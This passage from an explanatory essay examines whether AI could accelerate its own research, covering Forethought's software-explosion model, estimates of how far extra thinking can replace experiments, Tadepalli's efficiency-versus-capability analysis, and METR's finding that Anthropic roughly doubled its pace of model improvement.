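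### Extending the ratio

For most of history, humanity was in a similar loop, in which a larger population produced more ideas and better technology supported a larger population. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reports the economist Michael Kremer's finding that the population's growth rate over the past million years was roughly proportional to its size. This is good evidence that having more people can accelerate progress even when nobody thinks faster.

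Population growth also shows the risk of extending a trend. In 1960, a model by von Foerster and colleagues projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Technology kept improving, but it no longer brought a matching increase in people. The feedback loop between chips and AI researchers would break in the same way if better chips stopped bringing more researchers.

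The ratio of β to λ may have changed as well. Density now doubles about every ten years, or about 7% growth a year. If research effort were still growing at 7%, the same calculation would give a ratio of about 1, and growth would no longer accelerate. The true ratio would be higher if density growth were continuing to slow.

Density may be the wrong measure, however, because the number of AI researchers a budget can support depends on performance per dollar. That has recently grown by about 49% a year, mainly through better design. If that growth were steady, the ratio would be below 1 as long as research effort grew more slowly. But Bloom and colleagues didn't measure the research effort behind these gains, and some of them, such as those from switching to less precise numbers, can't continue for long.

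Physical limits would eventually end the acceleration even with a favourable ratio. Transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms, and Jones's equation doesn't include this limit. Suppose chips had only five doublings left. If the number of AI researchers grew in proportion to chip performance, those doublings would take about 62 months with λ at 0.75, compared with 120 months at the old pace. Chips would end up only 32 times as good in either case.

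## Can AI speed up its own improvement if its computing power is fixed?

Better AI can probably speed up AI research on a fixed stock of chips, but nobody knows whether the research would then keep getting faster. The answer depends largely on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and an attempt to measure this at leading AI companies gave two opposite results. In 2026 Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before. AI was apparently the main reason, but the company's computing power was also growing.

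AI could find better ways to use the chips that already exist, as well as build better ones. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that sceptics of an intelligence explosion often ask whether AI could build better chips fast enough. Software can change much faster than chips, since an AI company can change a training method within weeks, while a new chip process takes TSMC five to seven years. Software here includes the design of the network, the training method, the training data, and the programs that let a model use tools or work in teams.

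### A feedback loop without new chips

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models what happens after AI takes over all the research at an AI company. It supposes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as able as the person but thinks 30 times as fast. The computing power for experiments stays fixed. The model applies Jones's research equation to software:

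d*A*/d*t* = δ × (*L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*))^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of software, *L* is the amount of thinking, *C* is the computing power for experiments, and *a* is the weight of thinking in research. As before, λ reflects duplicated work and β reflects rising difficulty. Because AI does the thinking, *L* grows in proportion to *A*. With *C* fixed, progress accelerates if *a*λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* = *a*λ/β is above 1. This is the same condition as for chip researchers with fixed equipment. *r* is also the number of times software doubles when the total thinking done so far doubles. Forethought's central values are 0.5 for *a*, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which make *r* 1.2.

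The model assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. Automation immediately speeds this up by a factor of 2 to 32. At the median factor of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The table shows the next doublings for three values of *r*, with *a*λ held at 0.3 and no upper limit on software.

| *r* | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11 days | 40 days | 230 days |
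| 1.2 | 11 days | 8 days | 98 days |
| 2.4 | 11 days | 4 days | 70 days |

At the old pace, ten doublings would take 30 months. With the initial jump, the company completes them in under eight months, even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

The size of that jump depends partly on how fast the AI researchers think and how many there are. In Forethought's simple formula, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up software progress 5.5-fold (30^0.5), while having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up only 2.8-fold (30^0.3). The two together speed it up 15-fold. Five AI researchers surveyed expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast. Forethought chose a median estimate of 8-fold for software, below the formula's 15-fold, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

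The estimate of *r* starts from data on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Forethought then adjusts it in five steps:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers can improve a model after its main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
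| Researchers get no larger computers for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
| The easiest improvements are gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel, and several are judgement calls. Small changes to any of them could move *r* below 1, so Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers' central estimates also fall on both sides of 1, from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models.

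Software can't improve forever. Forethought guesses that the limit lies 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first fully automated systems, and assumes that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 factors of ten away, *r* drops below 1 after about six doublings. Progress would then start to slow but would still be much faster than today.

In about 60% of the model's many runs with randomly chosen inputs, at least three years of overall AI progress happen in one year. In about 20%, at least ten years do. Three years was the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The model leaves out growth in hardware, which would make progress faster, and pauses for safety checks, which would make it slower. The results hardly change in another version, where the company has to train each new AI system from scratch and uses some of its gains to shorten training.

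### When thinking can replace experiments

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need computing power. Forethought's formula includes experiments, but it assumes that extra thinking always increases research effort. With *C* fixed and *a* at 0.5, a hundred times as much thinking produces ten times as much research effort, which has no upper limit.

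Whether that is realistic depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company minimizing its costs will use σ% more computing per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements, each of limited use without the other, if it is below 1. Forethought's formula sets σ to exactly 1.

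Consider two laboratories that each start with one unit of thinking and one unit of computing power. In the first, σ is 2:

effort = ((√*L* + √*C*) ÷ 2)²

In the second, σ is 0.5:

effort = 2 ÷ (1/*L* + 1/*C*)

Now give each of them more thinking but no more computing power:

| Thinking | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 (Forethought) | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
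| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |
| Unlimited | no limit | no limit | 2 |

Researchers in the first laboratory can work out by reasoning much of what they would otherwise learn from experiments. In the second laboratory, untested ideas pile up, and adding any number of researchers can at most double the effort. The second formula is Amdahl's law for a task in which half of the work can't be sped up.

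In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that the feedback loop accelerates progress if σ is above 1 and λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if software gets easier to improve as it advances. In that case, human researchers could set off an intelligence explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

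### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four AI companies: DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They estimated each company's staff, wages, research computing and price of computing for each year, which gave them 27 observations, though the periods they list add up to only 25. They assumed that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025.

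Their first specification looks at how companies responded as computing became cheaper:

ln(research computing ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing)

The price of computing fell steeply compared with wages, and computing per employee rose even faster. This gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so thinking and computing would be good substitutes.

The second specification counts experiments instead of calculations. A test close to the size of the best current models needs more computing power as those models grow, so Whitfill and Wu divide a company's research computing by the computing it uses for training. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies kept spending a growing share of their money on computing. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable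 from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

The gap between the two specifications persists when Whitfill and Wu change the data:

| Data used | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
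| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as similar in every test. But the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, so pricing computing differently brings back the ceiling even in the first specification.

The weakest data are those on research computing. Whitfill and Wu had one figure, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a company could run constant. It also puts training computation on both sides of the second equation, which makes that equation's close fit to the data much less impressive.

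If the first specification were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The staff figures also include people who do no research. Wages, budgets and computing prices all followed strong trends over the same few years, and data from four companies can't separate their effects.

### Getting more out of each experiment

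Those who expect a software explosion reply that AI could make better use of a fixed amount of computing power, for example by running smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand small tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. However, small tests can miss methods that help mainly at large scale, as the transformer did.

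AI researchers could also make fewer mistakes and choose their experiments better. Suppose that a third of experiments fail because of programming errors. Removing the errors would yield 50% more results from the same computers. If only one experiment in ten produces a useful result, perfect choices would yield ten times as many useful results. Each of these large gains can happen only once. In Whitfill and Wu's model, such a one-off improvement raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. Progress would keep accelerating only if AI kept getting better at learning from small or few experiments.

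Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms will reduce the computing power that experiments need. That is true for an experiment of fixed difficulty, but if the company uses those algorithms to train a more advanced model, a test near the new frontier needs as much computing power as before.

Forethought's stronger reply is that companies have never had a growing supply of full-size experiments. Their computing power rose, but so did the size of their models, and software still improved quickly. A fixed stock of chips might therefore be less of a change than it seems.

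Researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* guessed that with a tenth of the computing power they would make progress about 40% more slowly, which also suggests that computing is not an overwhelming constraint today. If progress is proportional to computing power raised to a fixed exponent, that exponent is only about 0.22. But the researchers were imagining a tenfold drop in computing per person. In Forethought's scenario, the amount of thinking per experiment rises 900-fold, which nobody has experienced.

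### Cheaper AI labour and more kinds of task

Models of this sort usually assume that enough weak researchers can match one strong researcher. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI rejects this assumption in his October 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

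Tadepalli instead separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. A software explosion needs both, because each has a different limit.

If AI gets cheaper but can't do new kinds of task, people hold up the rest of the work. The highest possible research output, with unlimited AI labour, is

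human labour ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, at 0.61. Output can then rise at most about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and at most about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them.

If AI learns new tasks but doesn't use computing power more efficiently, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more work. Output then can't exceed the human and AI labour combined. For example, if the company's computers supply three times as much labour as its staff, research can go at most four times as fast as it would with the staff alone, however versatile the AI is.

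Tadepalli tests whether each kind of progress is fast enough by comparing its growth with that of research staff. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07, so efficiency barely passes the test.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Time horizons doubled about every 131 days from 2023, and by one estimate software accounts for 46% of that growth. METR's data on task lengths suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above 1.

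Both ratios are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are poor and describe the past. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck, since it had the lower ratio in 80% of draws.

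Faster gains in capability would therefore make little difference to the result. METR reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But even if the time horizon doubled every 110 days instead of 131, the capability ratio would rise by only about a fifth, and the efficiency ratio wouldn't change.

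The paper leaves out computing power for experiments, so its 49% figure applies to a world where AI researchers can test ideas without using any computing power. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only a gain in efficiency, and it assumes that AI never takes over every task. Leaving out computing power makes an explosion look more likely than it should, while the other two choices may make it look less likely.

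### Faster coding and faster research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much work their models do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August AI agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents worked less than the people did. Researchers also wrote code faster, and the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since records began in January 2025.

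These figures measure activity, and research can speed up much less than activity does. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the research goes at most twice as fast. Code output can rise far more than that, because people try ideas that weren't worth the effort when code took longer to write. One example, from the discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, is a team that now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

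OpenAI expects that overall progress has sped up by less than its figures for code and experiments. It also notes that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025, so the extra experiments aren't all due to AI. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

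METR's November tests showed a similar gap between doing tasks and judging what is worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but it may take months to learn whether a choice of research direction was right.

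### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The best evidence on research itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

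Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

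Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The benchmark results may also overstate how general the speed-up is, because the three measures of AI ability on which Epoch AI found faster progress all consist mainly of programming and mathematics.

If the doubling is real, AI must have increased the amount of research labour by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the increase in labour from the doubling. Suppose that software and training computation each used to provide half of all progress. If only software speeds up, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If labour and experiments matter equally for software progress, and only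 labour increases, it has to increase ninefold, the square of three. Cotra's range is four- to ninefold, rising to perhaps tenfold by now because the easiest improvements are made first.

Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about 12-fold, close to Cotra's figure. But in May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

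Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power for experiments didn't speed up as well. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, which is a separate budget. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses the formula

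software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if research computing stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing doubles too. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

The difference matters for a company with fixed computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck objection, in which faster thinking achieves little unless computing speeds up too. That follows only if research computing didn't speed up. Despite this argument, Davidson considers a later bottleneck plausible and thinks an explosion "still could go either way". He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even if that progress doesn't keep accelerating.

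A later bottleneck would be hard to predict. In the earlier example, where σ was 0.5 and thinking and computing had equal weight, effort could at most double. If computing had a quarter of the weight instead, effort could at most quadruple. Research at such a company could double in speed without more computing power for experiments, but after that it could double at most once more.
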